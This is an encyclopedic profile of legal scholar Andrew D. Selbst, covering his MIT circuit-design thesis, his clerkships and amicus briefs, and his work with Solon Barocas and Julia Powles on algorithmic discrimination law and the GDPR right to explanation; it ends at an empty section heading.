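# Andrew D. Selbst: from circuit design to a law professorship at UCLA

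## From circuit design to legal practice

Andrew D. Selbst is an American legal scholar and a professor of law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He studies what happens to existing law, such as discrimination, privacy and accident law, when companies and public agencies rely on new technology. His main interest is machine learning, which means building a program by fitting it to example data instead of writing its rules by hand. He began in engineering, earning three degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and designing chips for about three years before law school.

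According to his CV, Selbst joined UCLA School of Law as an assistant professor in spring 2020 and became a professor in summer 2024. The staff list on the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy's *Engage With ITLP* page also lists him as a professor. His promotion followed the usual course of the American tenure track, in which a university hires a junior scholar for a trial period of several years and then decides whether to grant a permanent post.

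Two terms from US discrimination law come up constantly in his work. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, or the explicit use of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when an employer throws away applications from women. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 40 kilograms, although nobody there lifts more than ten. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it keeps out far more women than men, and the job doesn't require it.

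### Physics, circuits and a hearing implant

Selbst earned two bachelor's degrees from MIT in 2004, one in physics and one in electrical science and engineering, and a Master of Engineering in electrical engineering and computer science in 2005. During his master's year he was a research assistant in MIT's Analog VLSI and Biological Systems Lab. (VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, which means putting great numbers of transistors on one chip.) His thesis supervisor, Rahul Sarpeshkar, worked there on electronics that were small enough and used little enough power to be implanted in the body. Another of Sarpeshkar's students, Benjamin Rapoport, described one of the lab's goals in *Neural Prosthetics for Paralysis* (2007) as a brain implant that would run for at least ten years on a small battery, with a thousand wireless recharges. Rapoport favored analog circuits because digital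 ones, though easy to program, consume too much power for a device that has to fit entirely within the skull.

In an analog circuit the exact voltage matters because it represents something continuous, such as the loudness of a sound, whereas a digital circuit treats every voltage as a one or a zero. An analog chip designer chooses the size of each transistor and the current through it, and tries to keep the circuit working as intended when the temperature changes or when manufacturing leaves supposedly identical transistors slightly different. In one part of his thesis circuit, Selbst reduced this mismatch by making all the transistors large.

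Engineers cannot think about every transistor while designing a whole system, so they rely on abstraction, which means describing a part of the system only by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what is inside or around it. For example, an amplifier with a gain of 10 turns 0.1 volt into 1 volt, and for most purposes its user needs to know nothing else. If this amplifier can deliver at most 10 milliamps, however, its output also depends on the load, which is whatever the user connects to it. A load of 1,000 ohms draws only 1 milliamp at 1 volt, so the amplifier works as described. A load of 10 ohms would need 100 milliamps, so the output drops to about 0.1 volt, no larger than the input. The description "gain of 10" is accurate only under certain conditions outside the amplifier, and it does not specify those conditions. Abstraction was the subject of a 2019 paper on fairness in machine learning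 that Selbst co-wrote.

Selbst ran into a limit of this kind as a student. For his master's thesis, *Clock Division as a Power Saving Strategy* (2005), he designed a radio receiver for a cochlear implant, a device that restores hearing by stimulating the inner ear electrically. Patients at the time wore the battery and sound processor behind the ear. The lab wanted everything under the skin except the microphone, which would sit in the ear and send sound to the implant by radio. This was partly for convenience, but Selbst called the social reason "perhaps more important", because a visible device marks its wearer as deaf and deafness carries a stigma.

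The receiver was part of a system limited to 100 microwatts of power. Speech needs a bandwidth of about 5 kilohertz; with less, Selbst noted, an "s" may sound like an "f". Sampling speech 10,000 times a second at ten bits a sample produces 100,000 bits a second. The radio wave carrying those bits ran at 27.12 million cycles a second. Waves in that range pass easily through a flap of skin, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserves a band there for industrial, scientific and medical devices. The receiver therefore handled about 271 cycles for each bit, far more than it needed. Its phase-locked loop, the circuit that keeps an internal clock in step with the incoming wave, would have used an estimated 135 microwatts at that speed, more than the limit for the whole system.

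To reduce power use, Selbst divided the signal's frequency by 16 as soon as it arrived, so that the loop ran at about 1.7 million cycles a second. The slower loop needed 5.8 microwatts and the divider 7.8, together about a tenth of the original power.

Dividing the wave, however, damaged the data. The transmitter marked a change of bit by turning the wave upside down, which shifted it by half a cycle, or 180 degrees. Dividing the wave by 16 shrank the shift by the same factor, to about 11 degrees. Such small shifts would have been manageable if they had accumulated steadily in one direction, but in simulation they sometimes went backwards. Selbst traced the fault to the flip-flops, the digital components that do the counting. In theory, a flip-flop responds to the edge of a clean square wave, but the incoming signal was a smooth sine wave, and a real flip-flop does not switch at exactly the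 halfway voltage. Inverting the wave could therefore remove an edge instead of adding one. The phase wandered at random among 32 positions, and Selbst calculated that it would be completely scrambled within 4 milliseconds. He did not describe the episode in terms of abstraction, but it is a good example of an abstraction failing, because the usual description of a flip-flop left out the switching threshold that determined whether this receiver worked.

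He solved the problem by modifying the transmitter to skip 16 edges, or eight full cycles, whenever the bit changed. The receiver divides this delay of 16 half-cycles by 16, leaving exactly one half-cycle, which a single logic gate can detect. He named the scheme "N-π shift encoding", where N is the number by which the receiver divides.

Selbst acknowledged that the scheme doubled the bandwidth of the data and pushed some of the signal outside the band that the FCC allows. The stray peaks were about 250 times weaker than the main one, but he conceded that they could be a problem. No one had yet built the chip, so the savings are estimates, not measurements. In his closing chapter he put the reduction at a factor of about twenty, which fits his own numbers only if one counts the loop and leaves out the divider.

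After MIT, Selbst worked as an analog chip designer at Cirrus Logic from 2005 to 2006 and as a design engineer at Analog Devices from 2006 to 2008. Both companies specialise in chips that connect physical signals, such as sound, to digital equipment.

### Law school and a rating for cable news

Selbst then attended the University of Michigan Law School, graduating cum laude in 2011 with a J.D. (Juris Doctor), the three-year graduate degree that most American lawyers take. He was also executive editor of the *University of Michigan Journal of Law Reform*, according to his biography at the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard. The post means more in the United States than it might elsewhere because students rather than professors run most American law reviews. They choose and edit the articles and publish some shorter pieces of their own, called notes.

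His own note, *The Journalism Ratings Board*, appeared in that journal in 2011. Selbst argued that the profit motive had pushed American news, especially cable news, towards sensationalism and partisanship, at the expense of the information citizens need to govern themselves. He proposed a board that would periodically rate news programs against principles of good journalism. It would publish reports, and the ratings would also appear on screen during the programs, much as parental guidelines do for entertainment.

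Selbst chose a rating because he judged that politics and law were both hostile to "command-and-control" regulation, in which the state tells a company what to do and punishes it for disobeying. A rating doesn't forbid anything, so it would influence channels only if viewers or advertisers thought worse of programs with low scores. An audience that enjoys partisan news may instead regard a bad mark from an official-looking board as a recommendation. A compulsory on-screen rating would also invite a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment limits the government's power to make people carry messages they reject.

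In the note, written at the start of his legal career, Selbst worked on a question that has stayed with him, which is what the law can do about a harmful practice when a direct prohibition is unavailable. The note is unrelated to machine learning, and reading his later theories into it would be a stretch.

### Courts, advocacy and a law firm

Between 2011 and 2016 Selbst changed jobs nearly every year, which is not very unusual for a young American lawyer. After a year as a privacy research fellow at New York University, he took the first of two clerkships. A clerk is usually a recent graduate who works directly for a judge for a year or two, researching the law and helping to draft opinions. In 2012–13 he clerked for Judge Dolly M. Gee of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, and in 2014–15 for Judge Jane R. Roth of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from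 Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Clerks see quite different work in the two courts, because a trial court deals with evidence, witnesses and disputed facts, while an appeals court mostly accepts the trial court's findings of fact and reviews whether the judge applied the law correctly.

In the year between, Selbst held the Alan Morrison Supreme Court Assistance Fellowship at Public Citizen Litigation Group, the legal arm of a consumer advocacy organisation in Washington. The group's work includes helping other lawyers whose cases have reached the Supreme Court. He also wrote about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for the Consumer Law and Policy Blog. In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down most of the FCC's rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Selbst called the decision bad for consumers, and a month later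 he criticised the FCC's response as politically weak.

His year at Public Citizen also led to the first of three Supreme Court cases in which he worked on an amicus brief, a written argument filed by someone who is not a party to the case. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* arose after non-dentists began offering teeth whitening in places such as shopping malls, for less than the state's dentists charged. The state's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent dozens of letters ordering them to stop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, treated this as a group of businesses shutting out their rivals. The board replied that it was a state agency and that federal competition law does not apply to a state's own acts.

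The case could affect licensing boards across the country, since working members of a profession very often sit on the boards that regulate it. Public Citizen filed its brief in August 2014. In February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the FTC. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it, and North Carolina had not supervised this one. The dissenters thought the inquiry should have ended once it was clear that the state had created the board as an agency.

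Selbst worked on a brief that the American Civil Liberties Union filed in February 2016 in *Birchfield v. North Dakota*, a Supreme Court case about drunk driving. The case concerned the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Several states had made it a crime for a driver under arrest to refuse an alcohol test, even when the police had no warrant. Danny Birchfield had refused a blood test in North Dakota. The Court heard his case together with those of a Minnesota driver who had refused a breath test and another North Dakota driver who had agreed to a blood test after an officer told him the law required it.

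In June 2016, the Court ruled that police may require a breath test, but not a blood test, without a warrant after a lawful drunk-driving arrest, and that a state may not criminally punish a driver for refusing a warrantless blood draw. It overturned Birchfield's conviction and upheld the Minnesota driver's. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that a breath test yields only an alcohol reading and leaves police nothing to store, while a blood test pierces the skin and gives them a sample that they can keep and from which they could learn far more.

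Neither result shows how much Selbst's work contributed to it. Many outside groups file briefs in prominent cases, and he lists himself as counsel of record, the lawyer formally responsible for a brief, only for his 2017 brief in the third case, *Carpenter v. United States*.

By the time of the *Birchfield* brief he had moved to private practice. From 2015 to 2016 he was a senior associate (an experienced salaried lawyer who is not a partner) in the communications group of the international firm Hogan Lovells. In January 2016 he wrote on the firm's data protection blog about an FTC report on how big data could open opportunities to people or shut them out. A few months later he left for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy organisation in Washington, where he was scholar in residence during the spring and summer.

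He turned to research full time at that point, he wrote in a biography for a 2017 conference, Analytics Frontiers' *Andrew Selbst*. His only description of his engineering career there was "Before law school, I designed circuits." He said his method was to combine the technical and legal literature to work out which regulatory problems machine learning poses. His engineering training probably made the technical half of that easier, although he did not say so in the biography.

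## Early privacy scholarship and the papers with Solon Barocas

Selbst spent his first year after law school as a privacy research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute. He helped organise a conference on mobile and location privacy that NYU ran with Princeton in April 2012. His CV also lists two talks from 2012 on a paper about the Fourth Amendment, one at NYU and one at the Privacy Law Scholars' Conference. The *Cardozo Law Review* published the paper the following year.

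### Privacy in context

Before a court can decide whether a police search was unreasonable, it has to decide whether the police carried out a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged public phone booth, courts have asked whether the government violated a "reasonable expectation of privacy". If it did, the police usually need a warrant; otherwise, the Fourth Amendment generally offers no protection. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson, in an abstract that appears in the American Judges Association's *So What Exactly Is A Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy?* (2019), says the Supreme Court has applied this test in more than forty cases without explaining what makes an expectation reasonable. But he thinks the test may be more coherent than its many critics allow.

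In *Contextual Expectations of Privacy*, Selbst (2013) argued that courts had lost touch with what people mean by privacy because they relied on yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether information was secret or whether someone acted indoors or outdoors. He conceded that these distinctions are convenient but argued that they miss a great deal. For example, a patient who describes an illness to a doctor no longer has a secret in the strict sense, but would rightly be angry if the doctor told the patient's employer.

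Selbst turned to contextual integrity to repair the test. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out this theory in her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Under the theory, every social setting has norms about what information people may gather and with whom they may share it, and information flows that violate those norms breach privacy. For example, a doctor may send a patient's details to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum was a leading internet scholar at NYU, so Selbst may well have come to the theory through his fellowship, although this is an inference.

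His main example was *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which investigators obtained a suspect's bank records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records because the bank already had the information. This reasoning is known as the third-party doctrine. Selbst thought the Court was wrong, because customers give a bank information for banking, and sending it to the police is a different flow of information, and a worse one by the norms of that setting. He also criticised later courts for applying the doctrine to other businesses as if they were all like banks.

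Selbst saw an opening in two recent cases that the government had lost. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS tracker to a car, and in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), they had brought a drug-sniffing dog to a front door. He thought the justices seemed willing to try new approaches but had no framework for privacy questions without a yes-or-no answer.

However, the convenience of the old distinctions deserves more weight than it gets in the argument. A police officer has to know before acting whether a warrant is necessary, and telling indoors from outdoors is much easier than working out the norms of banking. Expectations can also erode, because customers may come to expect police access if it happens often enough. Selbst's version guards against this by having judges consider whether the new flow is worse, as well as whether it is unexpected, but that is an open-ended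 value judgment. Even *Trojan Horse*, a critical essay, describes the theory as a dominant one, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented privacy scholars in law and computer science, but American privacy statutes still mostly rely on notifying people and offering them a choice. Selbst returned to the third-party doctrine in his *Carpenter* brief.

### How data mining can discriminate

Solon Barocas, now at Microsoft Research and Cornell University, was a student fellow at the Information Law Institute while completing a doctorate in media, culture and communication at NYU. His dissertation examined how large-scale data analysis affects different parts of the population. In an interview for *How Big Data Discriminates*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Selbst said their first paper grew out of a conversation with Barocas on a New York street. Barocas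 was finding ways that discrimination could arise without anyone intending it, and Selbst replied, "I think this breaks anti-discrimination law."

Barocas and Selbst posted a draft of *Big Data's Disparate Impact* in August 2014, and the *California Law Review* published the final version in 2016. The paper is about data mining, which means searching large datasets, often with machine learning, for patterns that help predict something. An employer might give a program records of past employees, let it work out which details distinguish the good ones, and then use it to score applicants. Barocas and Selbst explained the risks to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015).

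The risks begin with the definition of a good employee. It has to be something a computer can measure, such as monthly sales or years of service. Reasonable people will disagree about which measure is best, and each choice can affect groups differently. For example, if women have tended to quit a company sooner because it offered no parental leave, a program that selects for long service will probably rate women lower.

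The training data, the past examples from which the program learns, can also carry prejudice. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a program trained on those decisions may learn to do the same. Law professor James Grimmelmann gave an example when he reviewed the draft for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work. St George's Hospital in London trained an algorithm to imitate its staff's past assessments of medical school applicants. Those assessments had been racist and sexist, and the algorithm matched them 90% to 95% of the time.

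Even accurate records can mislead. In a footnote to their testimony, Barocas and Selbst pointed out that a hostile workplace may make people perform worse, so even a fair assessment of their work reflects discrimination. The sample may also be skewed. If a company has few older employees and the successful ones have unusual backgrounds, the program will mostly learn what successful younger employees have in common.

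Another problem is the choice of features, the details about each person that the program uses. Employers often give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about skill at the job. Members of some groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates, so a program that relies on reputation will overlook capable people from those groups more often. More detailed information would help, but employers would have to pay for it, and they get the university's name free with each application.

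Sometimes a feature is a proxy for something else, such as race. The software company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Because American neighborhoods are racially segregated, distance can also indicate race, so Evolv left it out. Other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst admitted there is no obvious point at which a correlation with race becomes too strong, or at which a feature becomes relevant enough to justify using it anyway.

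An employer could also use proxies on purpose, by searching for innocent-looking features that screen out a particular group. Barocas and Selbst called this masking and worried about it less than other commentators did. They reasoned that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an elaborate disguise.

### Why Title VII would miss much of it

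Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal statutes cover age and disability. Most of the problems above involve neither intent nor explicit use of a protected trait, so they aren't disparate treatment, and a rejected applicant's best option is usually a disparate impact claim. The applicant must first show that a practice disproportionately harms one group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

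Suppose a call center buys a program to predict which applicants will stay for at least a year. Out of 100 white and 100 Black applicants, the program selects 60 white and 40 Black applicants, so the Black selection rate is about 67% of the white rate. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are federal rules on hiring tests, generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The program would have to select at least 48 Black applicants to meet that standard. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, so the rejected applicants could probably get past the first stage.

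The call center then shows that people with high scores tend to stay longer, and that long service matters because training takes months. Under the Guidelines, an employer can validate a test by showing that it predicts an important element of job performance, or correlates significantly with it. The test doesn't have to be perfect. If the program relies heavily on commuting distance, its scores may reflect decades of housing segregation, but they still predict who will stay.

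Suppose that a version of the program without commuting distance would select 55 white and 48 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.87, and be almost as accurate. At the third stage, the applicants would have to find out that this version was possible, which is difficult without the software or the data. If the call center bought the program from a vendor, it may not have access to them either. Barocas and Selbst doubted that a plaintiff could show that an employer in this position had refused an alternative.

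They called models of this kind "too good" because the problem comes from accurate predictions in an unequal society. Models that are "not good enough" ought to be easier to challenge, but challenges to them may also fail. If supervisors have unfairly given some employees low ratings, a model trained on those ratings will predict low ratings for similar people. The model will appear to work well when the employer checks its predictions against the same supervisors' ratings.

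Courts differ on how strictly to interpret business necessity. Barocas and Selbst thought that only a very strict version, under which a test must measure a true minimum requirement of the job, would reliably catch faulty models, but that it would also end nearly all data mining in hiring. They didn't want that, because they thought data mining could do a great deal to reduce discrimination. They told the EEOC so and urged it to acquire the technical expertise to advise employers.

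Correcting a model's results afterwards raises a different difficulty, which Barocas and Selbst described as a conflict between two theories of discrimination law. Anticlassification holds that the law should stop people from treating individuals differently because of race or sex, whoever benefits. Antisubordination holds that it should break down the disadvantages of whole groups. Raising the scores of Black applicants to offset past discrimination fits antisubordination but violates anticlassification, and Title VII already forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. Barocas and Selbst concluded that solving the problem would require thoroughly rethinking what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. In their testimony, they made the more modest suggestion that employers can change the workplace as well as how they select workers. Better training or a more family-friendly schedule could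 help people succeed despite a model's prediction that they would fail.

### Reception and objections

In 2014, the draft won the IAPP's best paper award at the Privacy Law Scholars' Conference and a Privacy Papers for Policy Makers Award. That August, Barocas and Selbst made their case in a short piece for the *New York Times*. By June 2026, the paper had 39,769 downloads and 176,420 abstract views on SSRN, an online repository for research papers.

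Grimmelmann, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, described it as combining two traditions in internet scholarship. One was the NYU school around Nissenbaum, which he admired for its philosophical care and humane outlook. The other was a Princeton school around the computer scientist Ed Felten, which valued technical rigor and practical problem-solving. Selbst and Barocas had both been at NYU, and Barocas had by then moved to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

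Title VII may prohibit more than Barocas and Selbst concluded. Its text also forbids an employer to "classify" applicants in a way that tends to deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex, and a program that scores applicants arguably does this. On this reading, a court could object to a scoring system that worsens inequality even if its scores correlate with performance. But an employer would reply that a model with no information about race cannot classify anyone "because of" race, and courts might agree.

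Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) raised a different doubt in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, noting how hard it is to tell whether a human decision-maker has discriminated. Kim and Eisler (2026) take that point much further in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, an essay for the *Stanford Law Review Online*. They reject what they call a near-consensus that algorithms make civil rights enforcement harder, and they cite *Big Data's Disparate Impact* in their first footnote as part of the literature behind that view. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an investigator can rerun it with altered inputs, which no one can do with a manager's judgment.

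This matters because a plaintiff has to identify a particular practice that caused the harm. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action partly because thousands of managers had used their discretion in different ways. In 2025, by contrast, a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* described an AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. The plaintiff had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success, and one rejection arrived in less than an hour.

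Kim and Eisler are persuasive about the first stage of a claim, but Barocas and Selbst had largely assumed that plaintiffs would get past it and were concerned with the employer's defense. Kim and Eisler argue that a company unable to explain its model will struggle to justify it. Under the Guidelines, however, the call center could justify its model by showing that high scorers stay longer, even if it had no idea why. Kim and Eisler have a better answer on alternatives. They cite *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which Barocas co-wrote, for the finding that many different models often predict about equally well, so somebody who is able to look for a less discriminatory one will often find it.

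Kim and Eisler attribute the shortage of successful lawsuits to missing information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own results, not the rates for each group. They propose that investigators submit fictitious applications, that regulators gain the right to audit results, and that employers report outcomes by race and sex. They model the reporting proposal on an existing requirement that employers report the make-up of their workforce. The EEOC voted in July 2026 to publish a proposal to abolish that requirement, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

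### Federal enforcement in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs must prove that the specific practice directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. The call center in the example would have little trouble defending itself under that standard.

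The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, but it doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that Title VII itself is unchanged and that private plaintiffs can still sue. By late October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The burden therefore now falls mainly on private plaintiffs, who are the least able to get the data, according to Kim and Eisler.

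### Explanations, the FTC and generative AI

Barocas and Selbst returned to the problem of unexplained correlations in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), which received an honorable mention in that year's Privacy Papers for Policy Makers awards. They separated two complaints that people often combine when they call a model a black box. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous and intertwined for a person to follow, and unintuitive if a person can follow the rules but cannot see why they should work. A program that combines a thousand variables may be inscrutable. A rule that favors job applicants who use a certain web browser is easy to follow, but a reader can't tell from it why the browser matters or whether an employer should be allowed to consider it.

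The distinction limits what technical explanations can achieve. Computer scientists can sometimes simplify an inscrutable model, but the simplified version may only reveal a correlation that makes no intuitive sense. Barocas and Selbst therefore wanted developers to document how they had built a model, including why they had chosen its target and its data, so that outsiders could judge those decisions. Kim and Eisler observe that even inscrutability is not an obstacle at the first stage of a disparate impact claim, because plaintiffs need only compare the model's inputs with its outputs.

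Selbst and Barocas then worked with the computer scientist Manish Raghavan on *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), which examines explanations given to individuals. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed a decision, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. It assumes that the applicant can raise their income without changing anything else the bank considers. Someone who takes a better-paid job also loses their years of service with the old employer, which the bank may count against them. The bank may also have replaced its lending model by the time they reapply.

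In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Barocas and Selbst looked for an alternative to discrimination law. Besides enforcing competition law, the FTC can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. They argued that this power already covers discriminatory AI and reaches cases that most discrimination statutes miss. For instance, the FTC could pursue the vendor that sold the call center its program, or a company whose speech recognition works badly for some groups of customers. It could also investigate on its own initiative, without waiting for a victim to discover the harm.

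The proposal depends on a willing commission, but the FTC gave up bringing disparate impact cases in August 2026, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. One of its stated reasons was that such cases exceed its authority, the opposite of what Barocas and Selbst had concluded. A future commission could return to their view but would probably have to defend the change in court.

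Their most recent joint paper, *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), written with Jennifer Wang and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, turns to systems that produce text or images. The four argue that policymakers designed many of their tools for predictive AI, such as hiring scores, and cannot simply apply them to generative AI. An auditor can test the call center's program because it does one job and produces one kind of result. A general-purpose chatbot may screen applications at one company and write advertisements at another, so its developer cannot test every use in advance. The developer also shares responsibility with the many businesses that adapt the system.

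## Fellowships at Yale and Data and Society, and work with Julia Powles and danah boyd

Selbst was a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project from 2016 to 2019. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin founded the project in 1997 to study how law and new information technology affect each other. During his first year there, Selbst was also a visiting researcher at Georgetown University Law Center. From 2017 to 2019 he was also a postdoctoral scholar at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York. In November 2017 he presented an early version of "Negligence and AI's Human Users" at Yale, and he published the paper after moving to UCLA.

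Data & Society is an independent institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. The Microsoft researcher danah boyd, who writes the name in lower case, founded it in 2013. According to Data & Society's profile of Selbst, his work there asked whether legal concepts such as explanation, fault and liability need rethinking when courts apply them to machine learning.

### The right to explanation

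The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Two years earlier, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford had told a technical audience that it would create a right to an explanation of decisions made by algorithms, and the press took up the idea. In 2017 three other scholars with Oxford posts, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the regulation would not create such a right. Later that year, Selbst and Julia Powles, a legal scholar then at Cornell Tech and New York University, criticized both sides in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* for paying too little attention to the regulation's text.

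Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't mention an explanation, but Recital 71 does. The recital is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but isn't binding. Articles 13 to 15, however, require organisations that make such automated decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to tell them the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them.

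Wachter and colleagues distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. A credit scoring company can tell customers in advance what kinds of data it considers, but it can usually explain a customer's score only after producing it. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to inform people around the time they obtain the data, before any decision, so Wachter and colleagues concluded that these articles require only the general kind of explanation. They interpreted Article 15, which lets people request information later, in the same way because it uses the same words. They also thought that legislators had deliberately dropped a right to explanation of particular decisions from an earlier draft. They called the remaining right a "right to be informed". They were unhappy with this result, warned that the regulation might prove toothless, and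 proposed ways to strengthen it.

Selbst and Powles based their case on the word "meaningful". They were certain that the information must mean something to the person it concerns, who presumably has no technical training. They argued that the test should be whether the information enables that person to do something, such as contest the decision. At a minimum, it should let people exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law, so that a rejected applicant could work out whether she had a discrimination claim. They didn't want the law to prescribe one form of explanation, because that might rule out complex models that someone could usefully explain in another way. The translations gave them some support. The French text, for example, uses the phrase "informations utiles", or useful information.

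They accepted that explanations matter to a person's autonomy even when the person can't act on them. But they put usefulness ahead of dignity because nobody can say how much explanation autonomy requires, and they feared that such a vague interest would lose to a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets.

They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most machine learning models, once trained, always give the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the model covers every decision it makes. Suppose a lender gives applicants two points for each year in their job and one for each €1,000 of savings, subtracts five for a missed payment, and approves anyone with ten points. An applicant with three years in her job, €4,000 saved and one missed payment gets five points. From the general rule, she can see that the lender turned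 her down because of the missed payment, and she could have worked this out before applying.

However, Wachter and colleagues had already conceded that people can in principle predict the reasons for a decision when the model is simple and fully disclosed. The argument is weaker for a large neural network. Someone who knows that it always gives the same answer can run it again, but still won't know why it gave that answer. Selbst and Powles acknowledged that many machine learning systems were hard to explain at either level. They wrote that if a technology couldn't provide what the law required, organisations would have to change it or stop using it.

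They were more persuasive in arguing that a general explanation may not be meaningful to everyone. An unusual applicant may learn nothing from a list of the factors that matter most on average, even if a typical applicant learns a good deal from it, yet each applicant holds the right individually.

The article is sharper in tone than most of Selbst's work. He and Powles called their opponents' rhetoric "irresponsible" and predicted that the defendant in the first case on these provisions would cite the title of the Wachter paper. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, were skeptical for another reason. They argued that privacy law's reliance on individual rights has historically placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people, and explored moving from a right to an explanation towards a right to better decisions.

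### The EU court's answer

The question eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts. In the case that led to the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it replied that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her a better answer, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged that refusal in court, and the court asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

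In February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result in their own case. The right is mainly meant to let them give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. An organisation cannot satisfy it by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must still explain the decision even if its system is complex. For a credit score, the judges suggested, it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Selbst, Barocas and Raghavan examined the hidden assumptions behind such explanations in 2020.

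The judgment supports Selbst and Powles on most points. The judges found a right to an explanation in the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and gave it the practical purpose that the two had proposed. They also used Recital 71 as an aid to interpretation and compared the translations. They cited no scholars, but the article had probably reached them indirectly. In his independent opinion on the case for the CJEU in September 2024, Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour cited Selbst and Powles when he wrote that the phrase must "be understood functionally". The judges then adopted his conclusion that there is a genuine right to an explanation.

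A commentary by AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, also compared his reading to that of Selbst and Powles. It pointed out a tension in his opinion, which called for explanations simple enough for anyone to understand but complete enough for people to verify the result. The judges did not include the verification requirement in their ruling.

Wachter and colleagues were wrong about whether the right exists but correct about some of its limits. People are entitled to learn the "procedure and principles" behind a result, but not necessarily the algorithm. The right also applies only to solely automated decisions, although the CJEU interpreted that condition broadly in 2023, when it held that a credit score can count as such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. Wachter and colleagues had expected trade secrets to restrict the right heavily. Under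 the 2025 ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Five abstraction traps

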